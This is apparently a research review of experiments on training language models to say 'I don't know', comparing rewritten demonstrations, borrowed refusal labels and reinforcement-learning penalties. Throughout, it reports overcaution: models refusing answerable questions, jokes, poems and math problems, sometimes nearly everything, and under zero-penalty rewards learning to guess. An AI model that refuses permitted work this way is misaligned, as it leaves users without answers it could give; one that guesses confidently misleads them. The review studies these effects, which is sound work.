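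Most of the biographies that Recall Rewrite refused to write would have been inaccurate. For 224 of the 252 people refused, the model trained on the original answers got fewer than 40% of its claims right. It described Maja Jager, a Danish archer, as a Swedish singer who had competed in Eurovision. It was mostly right about only one of the 252, the Brazilian president Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva. A larger share of the refusals on WildHalu were unnecessary. Eight of the 55 were about entities that the model trained on the original answers described mostly correctly, including the drug Lovenox, about which all 21 of its claims were true.

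The number of refusals in the training data also had a large effect. Recall Rewrite had turned 302 OASST1 answers into refusals. When Becker and colleagues included only 100 refusals and kept the same rule for removing claims, the model refused 66 biographies instead of 252, and the share of true claims fell from 56.2% to 43.9%. The confidence filter did slightly better, with a share of 45.1% and about 2,000 more true claims. Recall Rewrite's lead over the simpler filter on biographies therefore seems to depend on its refusals.

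With refusals fixed at 100, looser rules for removing claims generally increased the number of true claims but lowered their share of all claims. On WildHalu, for example, accepting a single confirming question raised the number of true claims from 6,006 to 6,603 and lowered their share from 82.8% to 80.9%. A developer can use the thresholds to choose how much detail to give up for accuracy.

### Why the model's own answers did not help

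FLAME did slightly worse than the volunteers' answers in this comparison, although it had worked for Lin and colleagues in 2024. They also used OASST1, but with a much larger model, Llama-2 70B. For each prompt that called for facts, they showed the base model five similar prompts with the volunteers' answers and sampled ten answers from it. They kept the volunteers' answers to other prompts, such as requests for stories.

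The biographies' accuracy rose from 44.7% with volunteers' answers throughout to 49.5% with the mixture. False claims per biography fell from 26.8 to 19.5, while true ones fell only from 21.1 to 19.9. The model followed instructions about as well as before. When Lin and colleagues used the model's own answers for every prompt, it followed instructions slightly less well, so the volunteers' answers were still useful for training. On a separate set of knowledge-heavy prompts, however, accuracy stayed at about 54%.

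Model size is the most likely reason for the different results. A model's own answer can include details the model never learned. A base model will continue a biography with a plausible date of birth whether or not it has learned the real one, and training on an invented date still teaches the model to guess. A model with 4 billion parameters probably invents more of its details than one with 70 billion.

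Evidence Rewrite supports this explanation. It starts from the same kind of self-written answer, and checking the claims against Wikipedia raised accuracy on biographies from FLAME's 34.0% to 42.3%. Part of that gain came from first having the base model expand its draft, which gave the checker more to keep. Without this step, accuracy was 37.8%. Becker and colleagues didn't test a 70-billion-parameter model, so differences between the two model families or in how the studies generated the answers could also have contributed.

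Self-written answers also leave out facts that the annotator supplied and the model had learned but didn't happen to write down. Filtering and rewriting keep these facts, which may be especially useful because, in the experiments with short questions, demonstrating facts that a model recalls only sometimes could help it recall others.

### Varying only the share of known claims

The five versions differ in many ways besides how well they match the model's knowledge, so Becker and colleagues ran a more controlled test. They took 1,777 answers and 302 refusals and made three versions of the answers, in which all, half or none of the factual claims were known to the model. The prompts, the refusals, the training settings and any claims that needed no factual knowledge stayed the same.

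| Known share of factual claims | Claims per training answer | Biographies: refused | Share true | WildHalu: refused | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 16.5 | 214 | 51.8% | 97 | 84.7% |
| 50% | 13.8 | 13 | 39.5% | 45 | 78.7% |
| 0% | 12.6 | 4 | 39.1% | 22 | 79.0% |

Training only on known claims clearly gave the most accurate answers, which is the best evidence from ordinary instruction data that unknown claims do harm. But the versions with 50% and 0% known claims scored almost the same, so the experiment doesn't show that each additional unknown claim makes a model less truthful.

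One possible explanation is that a moderate share of unknown claims is enough to teach a model to guess. Another is answer length, which Becker and colleagues didn't hold constant. The 0% version had the fewest claims per answer because unknown claims are rarer in OASST1. Shorter demonstrations probably encourage shorter answers, which give the model fewer chances to make things up, and this could have hidden some additional harm. Length is unlikely to explain why the 100% version did best, since its answers were the longest.

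All three models were trained on the same 302 refusals, yet they refused 214, 13 and 4 biographies. In the 100% version, the model knew the facts in the answers, while many of the refusals replaced answers whose main facts it didn't know. Its uncertainty was therefore a useful clue to which prompts should get a refusal. In the 0% version, the answers also stated facts the model didn't know, so uncertainty was a much poorer clue. This fits the earlier argument that a model learns to refuse selectively only if it can detect something that distinguishes the refused prompts from the answered ones. It also means that an annotator's confident answers can keep a model from learning to refuse appropriately, even when the same dataset contains appropriate refusals.

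Because the 100% model refused to write so many of the difficult biographies, its share of true claims is measured on an easier set. The table can't separate the effect of that easier set from the effect of better writing.

About 79% of the factual claims in the volunteers' original answers were known to the model, but training on those answers gave 36.0% on biographies and 76.6% on WildHalu, worse than the 0% version. The original answers were longer, at 18.5 claims each, and gpt-5-mini had neither rewritten them nor added refusals. At least one of these differences must have affected truthfulness, so matching the model's knowledge probably doesn't explain all of Recall Rewrite's gain over the original answers.

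### Other ways to trade detail for truth

A developer can also drop whole demonstrations. Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Large Language Models to Follow Instructions and Hallucinate Less*, did this with 52,000 answers that GPT-4 had written, so another model stood in for the annotator. They had LLaMA-3-8B answer each prompt several times. An example counted as familiar if the model's answers agreed with one another and with GPT-4's. They then trained on the top 5% of examples, ranked in different ways:

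| Training examples | True claims, biographies | Instruction-following score |
|---|---|---|
| All | 41.9% | 64.3 |
| Top 5% by quality | 43.7% | 65.2 |
| Top 5% by familiarity | 55.6% | 48.6 |
| Top 5% by both | 50.5% | 64.6 |

Choosing examples by familiarity alone produced the most truthful model, but it was also the worst at following instructions. Si and colleagues attribute this weakness to ignoring other qualities, such as the prompt's complexity and the answer's fluency. Combining the familiarity and quality rankings restored the model's ability to follow instructions and kept over half of the gain in truthfulness. The quality ranking also serves as a control, showing that training on fewer examples explains little of that gain.

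*Knowledge Verification to Nip Hallucination in the Bud* (Wan, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compares three treatments for unfamiliar examples: dropping the example, replacing its answer with a refusal, and adding a short passage of background knowledge to the prompt. A language model had again written the answers. GPT-3.5 wrote the passage for each prompt that needed background knowledge, along with three multiple-choice questions. An example counted as unfamiliar if the base model did badly on the questions.

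Adding the passage is the closest of the three to the solution that theory suggests, because it shows the model some of what the writer knew. For Llama-2 7B, it reduced the share of answers containing a false claim on all four tests, by up to 5 percentage points, and barely changed helpfulness. Dropping the examples worked somewhat better overall. It lowered the share from 63.8% to 54.3% on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and by 1 to 4 points on the other three tests.

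Refusals lowered the TruthfulQA figure further, to 49.2% of the questions the model answered. But the model refused 36% of the questions, and its helpfulness score fell from 6.9 to 5.0 out of 10. Pythia 7B, which had less knowledge and so was trained on more refusals, refused 95% of the TruthfulQA questions. On one test, adding passages also raised the share of Pythia's answers with a false claim from 58% to 66%. Wan and colleagues suggest that Pythia had come to rely on having a passage in the prompt.

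To avoid losing detail, Wu and colleagues' method, UNIT, leaves the annotator's answer intact and adds a note at the end listing the claims for which the model's uncertainty is high. If there are more than ten, the note is instead a general warning that most of the answer is uncertain. Training on these notes didn't significantly change the helpfulness or truthfulness of the main answer.

However, the notes were not very useful as warnings. Wu and colleagues averaged how often the model flagged false claims and how often it left true claims unflagged. The model scored between 50% and 55% on this measure, where chance is 50%. It was considerably better at predicting which claims had low confidence scores, reaching 72% in the best case. The notes failed mainly because those scores are a weak guide to truth. Even with the best possible threshold, flagging claims by their scores would have reached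 only about 62%. A reader who relied on the notes would miss many errors and spend time checking true claims.

The right balance between accuracy and detail depends on the user, so Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Factuality on Demand*, trained a model to take an accuracy target as part of the prompt. To make the demonstrations, they took biographies written by a model and removed the claims it was least confident about, one at a time, until the rest met a target such as 90% true. They trained the model on versions of the same biography at several targets, so it could learn which details to drop as the target rose.

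| Accuracy target | Biographies meeting it before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 14.8% | 18.7% |
| 90% | 3.8% | 12.6% |
| 100% | 0% | 23.6% |

Mistral-7B-Instruct learned to respond to the target, which prompting alone hadn't achieved. It also included somewhat more facts at a given level of accuracy. But more than three-quarters of the biographies still missed the user's target. The success rate was higher at 100%, probably because those biographies were shorter, and a model can get three claims right more easily than thirty.

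### Refusals the model did not need

Biographies can show whether a model refuses to write about people it would have described badly, but they aren't designed to measure false refusals. Becker and colleagues therefore also used UnknownBench, which mixes answerable questions with unanswerable ones that rest on a false premise or mention things that don't exist. The rates below for answerable questions are calculated from the precision and recall they report.

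| Unanswerable questions | Refused unanswerable: original answers | Refused unanswerable: Recall Rewrite | Refused answerable: original answers | Refused answerable: Recall Rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False premises | 57% | 64% | 12% | 23% |
| Invented concepts | 44% | 66% | 12% | 27% |
| Ordinary questions with invented nouns | 51% | 79% | 24% | 47% |

Recall Rewrite made the model better at refusing unanswerable questions, but it roughly doubled refusals of answerable ones. Not all refusals of answerable questions were false refusals, because a small model can't answer every answerable question. Even so, the method did more harm than good on false premises, where the model refused 7 percentage points more of the unanswerable questions and 11 more of the answerable ones.

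Some of the unneeded refusals probably came from mistakes in the demonstrations. Of the 302 refusals gpt-5-mini wrote, 114 replaced answers in which no more than a quarter of the factual claims were unknown to the model. In one case, a user said that all pizzas are food and that they had eaten no food that day, then asked whether they had eaten any pizza. The volunteer correctly answered no, but gpt-5-mini replaced the answer with a refusal even though it had removed no claims. It also wrote refusals for requests such as "Tell me a funny joke!"

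The fine-tuned model also learned to refuse. On an instruction-following test, it refused 30 of 541 prompts, most of them requests for jokes, poems, riddles or opinions. The model trained on the volunteers' original answers refused none of those 30 prompts and followed the instructions on two-thirds of them. On the prompts that drew no refusal of any kind, the two models did equally well. In effect, gpt-5-mini stood in for an annotator who refuses requests that the model being trained can handle, and a fairly small number of such refusals was apparently enough to teach false refusals on similar prompts.

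## Experiments with refusals that reflect someone else's ignorance

No experiment seems to have trained a model on refusals from people who didn't know the answers. The nearest substitute uses a second model as the ignorant annotator. Researchers write "I don't know" as the answer to each question the second model gets wrong, then train the first model on the result. The evidence that a writer's ignorance teaches a model to withhold answers comes mostly from one experiment of this kind.

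### Labels borrowed from another model

Cheng and colleagues sampled ten answers from Llama-2-7b-chat to each of about 79,000 TriviaQA questions. The demonstration for each question was one of these answers if all ten were correct, and otherwise a fixed sentence saying that the question was beyond the model's knowledge. They built two more training sets in the same way from Mistral-7B-Instruct and Baichuan2-7B-chat, which are about the same size. Then they trained a copy of Llama-2-7b-chat on each set and tested the copies on 11,313 new questions. The table gives shares of all test questions.

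| Source of the labels | Correct | Wrong | Refused, and didn't know | Refused, but knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama itself | 28.57% | 6.00% | 46.19% | 19.24% |
| Mistral | 18.35% | 3.31% | 50.65% | 27.68% |
| Baichuan | 8.85% | 1.71% | 53.07% | 36.37% |

Before this training, 45.05% of the test questions counted as known to Llama under the same ten-out-of-ten rule. Llama refused about 43% of these known questions after training on its own labels, 61% after training on Mistral's and 81% after Baichuan's. It therefore refused more of them when the labels reflected another model's knowledge gaps, as the argument from imitation predicts.

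But Llama refused 43% of the questions it knew even when every "I don't know" in training matched one of its own failures, so the mismatch from borrowed labels can explain only the increase above 43%.

The borrowed sets also seem to have contained more refusals, which could explain the rise without any mismatch. Cheng and colleagues attribute the drop in correct answers to the many refusals in these sets, though they show the shares only in a chart, without exact numbers. In a separate test, they made the threshold for Llama's own labels stricter, which turned more answers into refusals. The trained model then refused more often, so a higher share of refusals seems to have an effect of its own.

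The table suggests that the borrowed labels mostly made Llama more likely to refuse any question, though this is a rough test. If they had instead taught it to refuse the wrong questions, it should have become worse at separating what it knew from what it didn't. With its own labels, Llama refused 84% of the questions it didn't know and 43% of those it knew. The odds of refusal (refusals divided by answers) were therefore 5.3 and 0.75, a ratio of 7.1. The ratio barely changed with borrowed labels, at 7.4 with Mistral's and 6.7 with Baichuan's. Another standard measure of separation, *d′*, fell somewhat more, from 1.2 with Llama's own labels to 1.1 with Mistral's and 1.0 with Baichuan's. Accuracy on the questions Llama answered stayed between 83% and 85% with all three sets of labels.

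This may be because the three models tend to fail on the same questions. Llama's uncertainty would then predict another model's refusals fairly well, as in the earlier case of an annotator who is ignorant of the same things as the model. A person's knowledge gaps could overlap much less with Llama's, so training on human refusals may make a model refuse the wrong questions more often than these results suggest.

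The borrowed sets probably also included answers to questions that Llama couldn't answer, which should encourage guessing. Wrong answers still fell, so the refusals must have outweighed any encouragement to guess. Wrong answers rose in Wee and Baghdadi's experiment, where the borrowed labels contained fewer refusals. In both studies, the model may simply have learned how often to refuse.

### A control for the number of refusals

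A better comparison would use the same questions and the same number of refusals in both training sets. Researchers could arrange this by choosing equal numbers of questions that only Llama knows and that only Baichuan knows. With 10,000 questions, the labels might look like this:

| Questions | Number | Llama's labels | Baichuan's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both models know | 4,000 | Answer | Answer |
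| Only Llama knows | 1,000 | Answer | Refusal |
| Only Baichuan knows | 1,000 | Refusal | Answer |
| Neither knows | 4,000 | Refusal | Refusal |

Each set has 5,000 answers and 5,000 refusals, and the sets differ only on the 2,000 questions in the middle rows. The answers should come from the TriviaQA answer key, not the two models, to rule out differences in style. If Baichuan's labels still caused more false refusals, the number of refusals couldn't be the reason.

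A third set could test the effect of the proportion of refusals alone. It would use Llama's labels but leave out half of the answers, so that refusals made up 67% of the set and none were for questions Llama could answer. If this set caused as many false refusals as the borrowed labels did in 2024, the mismatch would explain few of them.

The test questions should come from the same four groups. A model that has become more likely to refuse in general would refuse more questions in every group. If it has instead learned Baichuan's particular gaps, it would refuse more of the questions that only Llama can answer than of those that both models can answer.

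The number of refusals in the training data doesn't alone determine how often a model refuses. In the controlled test by Becker and colleagues, models trained on the same refusals later refused at very different rates. But that test varied only the other answers, so it can't show the effect of refusals that reflect someone else's ignorance.

### Why a model's own labels still cause false refusals

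Training a model to refuse the questions it gets wrong is an established method for reducing hallucination. Zhang, Diao and Lin (2023), in *R-Tuning*, compared the knowledge in the training data with the model's own, taught the model to decline questions outside its knowledge, and found that this ability carried over to other tasks. Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023), in *Alignment for Honesty*, proposed a measure of its main side effect:

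over-conservativeness = questions answered correctly before training and refused after it ÷ all questions answered correctly before training

The rule for labeling questions accounts for part of the overshoot. Cheng and colleagues label a question as known only if all ten sampled answers are correct. If a model answers a question correctly nine times out of ten, the chance of this is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so the question would usually be labeled unknown. Training then teaches the model to refuse a question it would normally get right, and the evaluation counts that refusal as appropriate.

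*Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) reports that Llama-2-7b-chat answered 54.0% of TriviaQA test questions correctly when asked each one once, compared with the 45.05% that counted as known under the stricter rule. Training the model on its own labels therefore eliminated nearly half of its correct answers, and Cheng and colleagues' count of false refusals leaves out some of that loss.

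Zhu and colleagues also trained this model to refuse TriviaQA questions it had failed, using four refusals for every answer. It still got 41.3% of the questions right, well above the 28.57% that Cheng and colleagues report for their model. One likely reason is that Zhu and colleagues didn't require ten correct answers out of ten, so they trained the model to refuse fewer questions it could usually answer. They also used far fewer examples and fewer passes over the data, so the comparison is loose. Still, it suggests that the choice of which questions to refuse matters as well as the number of refusals.

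A second cause of overshoot is what Zhu and colleagues call *static conflict*, in which a model can represent two questions in nearly the same way even though they have opposite labels. For example, a model might give the right birthplace for one minor composer and the wrong one for another, so the first question is labeled with an answer and the second with "I don't know". In several models and datasets, Zhu and colleagues found many refused questions whose representations closely matched those of answered questions, with a similarity above 0.97 on a scale where 1 means the same direction.

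A simple calculation shows why such conflicts favor refusal. Suppose a model can't tell the questions in a group apart, and a share *r* of them have refusals as their demonstrations. After training, it gives "I don't know" a probability of about *r* on each of them. If its best answer to a question would have probability *c* among all the answers it might give, a model that always picks its likeliest response refuses when

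*r* > (1 − *r*) × *c*

With *c* = 0.6, refusal is the most likely response once *r* exceeds 0.375. It can be the most likely with less than half the probability because it is always the same sentence, while the remaining probability is split among different answers. This is only an approximation, because real models generate one word at a time.

*Delineating Knowledge Boundaries for Honest Large Vision-Language Models* (Song, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports a consistent result for LLaVA-1.5, a model that answers questions about pictures. The study used Cheng and colleagues' recipe and counted a question as known if at least seven of ten answers were correct, so only about 40% of the demonstrations were refusals. Fine-tuning still lowered the 7B model's correct answers from 45.8% to 34.4% of all questions, and the 13B model's from 49.9% to 34.4%. The labels came from each model's own answers,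 so the study doesn't test refusals that reflect someone else's ignorance. No one appears to have repeated the comparison with Mistral's and Baichuan's labels.

The third cause, *dynamic conflict*, is that a model's answers change during training. Zhu and colleagues briefly fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on questions it already answered correctly and confidently. Afterwards, it gave the right option a higher probability on 69% of the MMLU multiple-choice questions where that probability had been below 50%. A label of "I don't know" based on the original model could therefore be out of date before training ended. But the 69% includes even tiny gains. On open-ended TriviaQA questions, where the researchers counted correct answers among ten samples, the model improved on only 12–23%.

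Their remedy, CRaFT, leaves out failed questions that are improving. From the rest, it chooses as refusals the questions on which the model is least certain, and as answers those on which it is most certain. The table compares it with choosing refusals by correctness alone, for Llama-3-8B-Instruct:

| Training | MMLU: correct / wrong | TriviaQA: correct / wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.8% / 33.1% | 66.8% / 33.2% |
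| Refusals chosen by correctness | 63.9% / 21.6% | 45.4% / 13.2% |
| CRaFT | 53.3% / 9.6% | 43.5% / 10.9% |

Zhu and colleagues designed CRaFT to reduce false refusals, yet it left the model with fewer correct answers than the simpler method on both tests. Its advantage comes from avoiding wrong ones. They rank the methods by a score that works out to

score = correct − wrong × (correct before training ÷ wrong before training)

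On MMLU, this scoring subtracts about two correct answers for every wrong one, and the score rises from 20.4 to 34.0. If it subtracted only one, the score would rise much less, from 42.3 to 43.7.

Using certainty without the check for improving questions restored some correct answers on TriviaQA, from 45.4% to 49.1%, but it also raised wrong answers from 13.2% to 18.0%. This looks more like a general increase in answering than an improvement in selecting which questions to refuse. Conflicting labels are still a plausible cause of false refusals, but these experiments don't establish how many they cause.

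### Errors that a model can learn to refuse

Refusal training can work only if something distinguishes the questions a model gets wrong from those it gets right. Cheang and colleagues tested this on LLaMA-3-8B with associated errors, like the "Chicago" answer described earlier, and unassociated errors, which are guesses not based on a strong association.

The researchers trained one copy of the model to refuse 1,000 unassociated errors and another to refuse 1,000 associated ones. They also trained both copies on 1,000 answers that the original model had gotten right. They then tested each copy on 200 new questions of each kind.

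The copy trained on unassociated errors refused 82% of new questions with unassociated errors. It refused only 28% of those with associated errors, about the same as the 29.5% it refused among questions the original model had answered correctly. The copy trained directly on associated errors did little better, refusing only 33% of questions with such errors.

The kind of error depends heavily on how well known the subject is. For the least-viewed subjects on Wikipedia, 94% of the model's answers were unassociated errors and 5% were correct. For the most-viewed subjects, 52% were correct, 34% were unassociated errors and 14% were associated errors. A model trained this way should therefore learn to be cautious about obscure subjects but keep making many of its mistakes about famous ones.

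A model might learn something similar from human refusals, because people also tend to know less about obscure subjects. As discussed earlier, this could make a large model refuse many questions it would have answered correctly, and it would leave the associated errors in place.

### Refusals when documents don't help

Refusal training can also go wrong when an assistant searches for documents before answering, as many do. In *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen-2.5-7B with R-Tuning, using labels from the model's own failures. They tested it with no documents and with ten irrelevant ones. The table covers only the roughly 150 questions that the original model usually answered correctly without documents.

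| Documents | Training | Correct | Wrong | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 78.3% | 21.7% | 0% |
| None | R-Tuning | 55.9% | 33.6% | 10.5% |
| Ten irrelevant | None | 14.5% | 50.0% | 35.5% |
| Ten irrelevant | R-Tuning | 13.8% | 18.4% | 67.8% |
| Ten irrelevant | Refusal training with irrelevant documents | 57.2% | 15.8% | 27.0% |

Without documents, R-Tuning lowered the share of correct answers by 22 points. False refusals account for less than half of that drop and new wrong answers for the rest, so the training also seems to have damaged the model's ability to recall facts. A study that reported only refusals would leave out these wrong answers.

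When the documents were irrelevant, false refusals nearly doubled, but the share of correct answers barely changed. The model mostly refused questions it would otherwise have got wrong because of the documents. These refusals count as false because the model could have answered without the documents, but they did little harm compared with the untrained model.

In the last row, Zhou and colleagues put irrelevant documents into the training prompts and demonstrated an answer whenever the model knew one without them. The model then answered 57.2% of the questions correctly. The training still included refusals, so the improvement probably came from practice at ignoring the documents and using its own knowledge.

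### Overlap with safety refusals

A model might also say "I don't know" too often because of demonstrations that have nothing to do with knowledge. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares refusals for ignorance with refusals for safety. The researchers wrote 213 sets of four closely matched prompts: one about something unknowable, one unsafe, and a harmless, answerable version of each. They measured how the internal states of six models changed between each answerable prompt and its refused counterpart.

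The two changes pointed in similar directions, with a similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they agreed most. A classifier trained on safety refusals correctly classified 80–86% of ignorance cases, but one trained on ignorance cases was only 58–63% accurate on safety refusals, where chance is 50%. Son and colleagues kept only prompts on which all six models behaved as intended, so the overlap could be weaker in ordinary use.

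Models also gave substantially fewer correct answers to knowledge questions when they learned safety refusals before ignorance refusals, but they lost few correct answers when the order was reversed. Safety refusals in a training set could therefore add to false refusals of ordinary questions. An experiment on annotators' ignorance would need to give every copy of the model the same number of safety refusals at the same point in training.

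### Doubt that stops short of refusal

An unsure annotator may write "I think it was Leipzig" instead of refusing. A model that copies such phrases could become *underconfident*, meaning that it sounds less sure than its accuracy warrants. Suppose that annotators who write "I think" are right 60% of the time, and that the model would be right on 95% of the same questions. If the model learns to say "I think" on questions like these, readers who take the phrase to mean 60% will underestimate its accuracy by 35 percentage points. Counting refusals would not reveal this problem, because the model still answers the questions.

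Yang and colleagues write demonstrations whose stated confidence is based on the model's accuracy across several sampled answers. If nine out of ten are correct, the demonstration gives a confidence of about 90%, followed by the answer. Another version expresses confidence in words instead of numbers. Because the confidence comes from the model's own accuracy, this method tests matched doubt. No study seems to have adapted it to borrowed doubt, but researchers could do so by training Llama on Baichuan's confidence levels, then checking how often Llama is right when it states 60% confidence.

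Doubt can also be hard to distinguish from refusal. Yang and colleagues noticed that trained models occasionally used a refusal phrase and gave the correct answer in the same response. An evaluation that searches for such phrases would count these responses as refusals, although the user got the answer.

Zhou and colleagues' results show that confidence should be measured separately from refusals, because a model can become better calibrated by one measure while withholding more of what it knows. The researchers estimated confidence from how well a model's repeated answers agreed, then scored it with the Brier score. This is the average squared difference between confidence and correctness, so lower is better. When Qwen answered without documents, R-Tuning improved its score from 0.245 to 0.191, but its false refusals rose from zero to 10.5%.

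They also found that models without refusal training were slightly underconfident on the questions they knew best, and on most kinds of question when one of ten documents contained the answer. Agreement between answers isn't the same as confident wording, but the finding suggests that an assistant can be underconfident without having learned it from unsure annotators.

### What an experiment with human refusals would need

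A direct test would have people answer questions from memory, writing "I don't know" when they don't. Researchers would put the same questions to a base model many times to find which ones it usually answers correctly. Before any training, they could then compare how often people refuse those questions with how often they refuse the rest. If people refused the rest much more often, their refusals might be fairly good training data despite coming from someone else's ignorance.

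The researchers would then fine-tune copies of the model on the same questions with equal numbers of refusals. One copy would get refusals on questions people declined to answer, another on questions the model failed, and a third on random questions, as in Kang and colleagues' experiment. People also misremember things, so the researchers should replace any wrong answers they give with correct ones. Otherwise the experiment would mix learned refusals with learned errors.

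Such a test needn't take much work. Cheang and colleagues changed a model's behavior substantially with 2,000 training examples. If three people each answered 2,000 questions at a minute per question, they would spend 100 hours in total. If some annotators knew a lot about sport and others knew a lot about music, researchers could also test whether the model learns to refuse by topic.

The most informative variation would be to train a larger base model on the same human refusals. It could answer more of the questions that the annotators refused, so if it imitated them, it would produce more false refusals. But larger models may also be better at recognizing which questions they can answer. When Cheng and colleagues trained Llama-2-70b-chat on its own labels, it falsely refused 10.8% of all questions, compared with 19.2% for the 7B model, although its training set also contained fewer refusals.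 So it is unclear whether annotators' ignorance would do more or less harm as models improve.

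## What later training changes, and what finished models show

Most of the experiments described so far stop after supervised fine-tuning, but developers usually follow it with preference training and reinforcement learning before releasing an assistant. These stages could remove or strengthen a habit of guessing or refusing that the model picked up from demonstrations, depending largely on how "I don't know" is scored.

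### How a score can teach a model when to answer

Reinforcement learning scores the model's own answers instead of training it to copy someone else's demonstrations. If the model states a birthday for a composer it knows nothing about, it will be wrong 364 times in 365, and those errors will lower its score whether or not an annotator could have found the date. Developers still need correct answers for grading, but they don't need a list of what the model knows, because its errors show where its knowledge ends. Schulman and Goldberg favored reinforcement learning for this reason.

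Say that a correct answer earns 1 point, a refusal earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *c* points. A model with a probability *p* of being right earns *p* − *c*(1 − *p*) on average by answering. That is better than refusing when

*p* > *c*/(1 + *c*)

With *c* = 3, the threshold is 75%. A model that is 80% likely to be right gains 0.2 points on average by answering, and one that is 70% likely to be right loses 0.2. The threshold is 50% with a penalty of 1 and 90% with a penalty of 9.

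With *c* = 0, the threshold is zero, so any chance of being right makes answering worthwhile. A random date for the composer's birthday scores 1/365 of a point on average and an honest refusal scores nothing, so reinforcement learning with this reward would strengthen a habit of guessing.

A common method, GRPO, samples several answers to the same question and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a group with one refusal and one wrong answer. If both score −1, neither beats the average and the model learns nothing from the group. If the refusal scores 0 instead, it beats the average of −0.5 and becomes more likely. In a group with one refusal and one correct answer, the refusal scores below the average and becomes less likely.

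This works only if the model sometimes refuses. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, derive how strongly a group of *n* samples pushes a model toward one of two choices. Applied to answering and refusing, the average push toward answering is

(*n* − 1) × *h*(1 − *h*) × [*p* − *c*(1 − *p*)]

where *h* is the probability that the model answers. The middle factor is 0.25 when the model refuses half the time and about 0.01 when it refuses 1% of the time. At 1%, only about 8% of groups of eight contain any refusal to compare with the answers. Demonstrations that never include "I don't know" could therefore slow down later training even if its reward is well designed. Researchers usually get around this by telling the model in the prompt that it may refuse.

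### Tests of rewards that penalize wrong answers

Wei and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on questions from CRAG, a question-answering benchmark, with *c* = 1. For comparison, they fine-tuned one copy on the reference answers, which stand in for an annotator who always finds the answer. They trained another copy with R-Tuning, replacing the reference answer with "I don't know" whenever none of 256 sampled answers was correct. The table gives averages over CRAG and three other benchmarks when the models had no documents to consult.

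| Training | Correct | Wrong | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| SFT on reference answers | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0% |
| R-Tuning | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% |
| RL, refusals scored like errors | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
| RL, refusals scored 0 and errors −1 | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

The model stopped refusing after fine-tuning on reference answers, and also after reinforcement learning that gave no credit for refusals. When refusals scored better than errors, wrong answers fell by more than half, and the share of correct answers fell by only about one percentage point.

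R-Tuning produced nearly as many refusals as reinforcement learning but far fewer correct answers, so reinforcement learning seems to have been better at teaching the model which questions to refuse. However, fine-tuning on reference answers also lowered the share of correct answers, without any refusals, so part of the difference may have another cause.

The two methods differed even more on grade-school math, which neither had used for training. The R-Tuning model refused 91.3% of the problems and solved 2.4%. The model trained with reinforcement learning refused 2.7% and solved 84.6%, slightly more than before training. So demonstrations of refusal can affect how a model performs on tasks unrelated to the facts it lacks, even when researchers match the demonstrations to what the model knows.

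Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for refusing, this time with retrieved documents. If a refusal earns *b*, the threshold becomes (*b* + *c*)/(1 + *c*).

| Reward for refusing | Threshold | Correct | Wrong | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

They consider the refusals in the last row excessive. Compared with the row above, correct answers fell by 6.1 points and wrong answers by 3.6. That is worse overall if a wrong answer does as much harm as a correct answer does good, but better if it does three times as much harm.

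The same issue arises in *Honesty over Accuracy*, in which Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) trained Qwen3.5-4B on difficult math problems with several penalties for wrong answers. With no penalty, the model solved 88.6% of the problems and got 11.4% wrong. A penalty of 1 reduced errors to 6.25% and lowered correct answers by only one percentage point. A penalty of 10 reduced errors to 2.75%, but the model refused to answer 34.4% of the time. At least two-thirds of those refusals must have replaced correct answers, because the model trained without a penalty was wrong only 11.4% of the time.

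These would count as false refusals under the standard used in earlier sections. But a penalty of 10 implies a threshold of 91%, so the reward favors refusing a problem that the model would solve 85% of the time. Whether such a refusal is a mistake depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do.

### Learning when to refuse, or only how often

The threshold formula describes the best decision on each question, but training doesn't necessarily teach a model to decide question by question. Bottman and Oblomkov tested this with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on grade-school math. When it answered, the model was right about 70% of the time before training, so on average answering stops paying at a penalty of 2.34. They tried penalties on both sides of that value:

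| Penalty for a wrong answer | Threshold | Refused after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 37% | 1% and 3% in two runs |
| 1.9 | 65% | 3% |
| 2.9 | 75% | 6% |
| 9.4 | 90% | at least 99% in both runs |

At a penalty of 2.9, the model kept answering because its accuracy rose above 75% within 40 training steps. At 9.4, its accuracy reached only 77–80%, and it stopped answering almost entirely, refusing even every problem it had solved in all eight attempts before training. With the lower penalties, it still answered most problems on which its success rate was below the threshold. The model had largely learned a single policy for all problems, like the models in earlier experiments that learned how often to refuse but not when.

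At a penalty of 2.9, the model was somewhat selective, refusing 11% of the problems it had solved in five or fewer of eight attempts and 1% of the others. Mohamadi and colleagues found more selectivity on logic puzzles. With moderate penalties, a small model refused 60–95% of hard puzzles but only about 5–15% of easy ones. With a penalty of 10, it refused 97% of easy puzzles after about 80 steps but only 10% after 300, so stopping at step 80 would have made the penalty look far too high. With a penalty of 20, it eventually refused everything.

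Factual questions may be harder to learn from than math, because a model shows few visible signs of whether it knows an obscure fact. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B on trivia questions with four versions of reinforcement learning and found no consistent gains from the changes they tested. Each run used only 504 questions, so longer training might have worked better.

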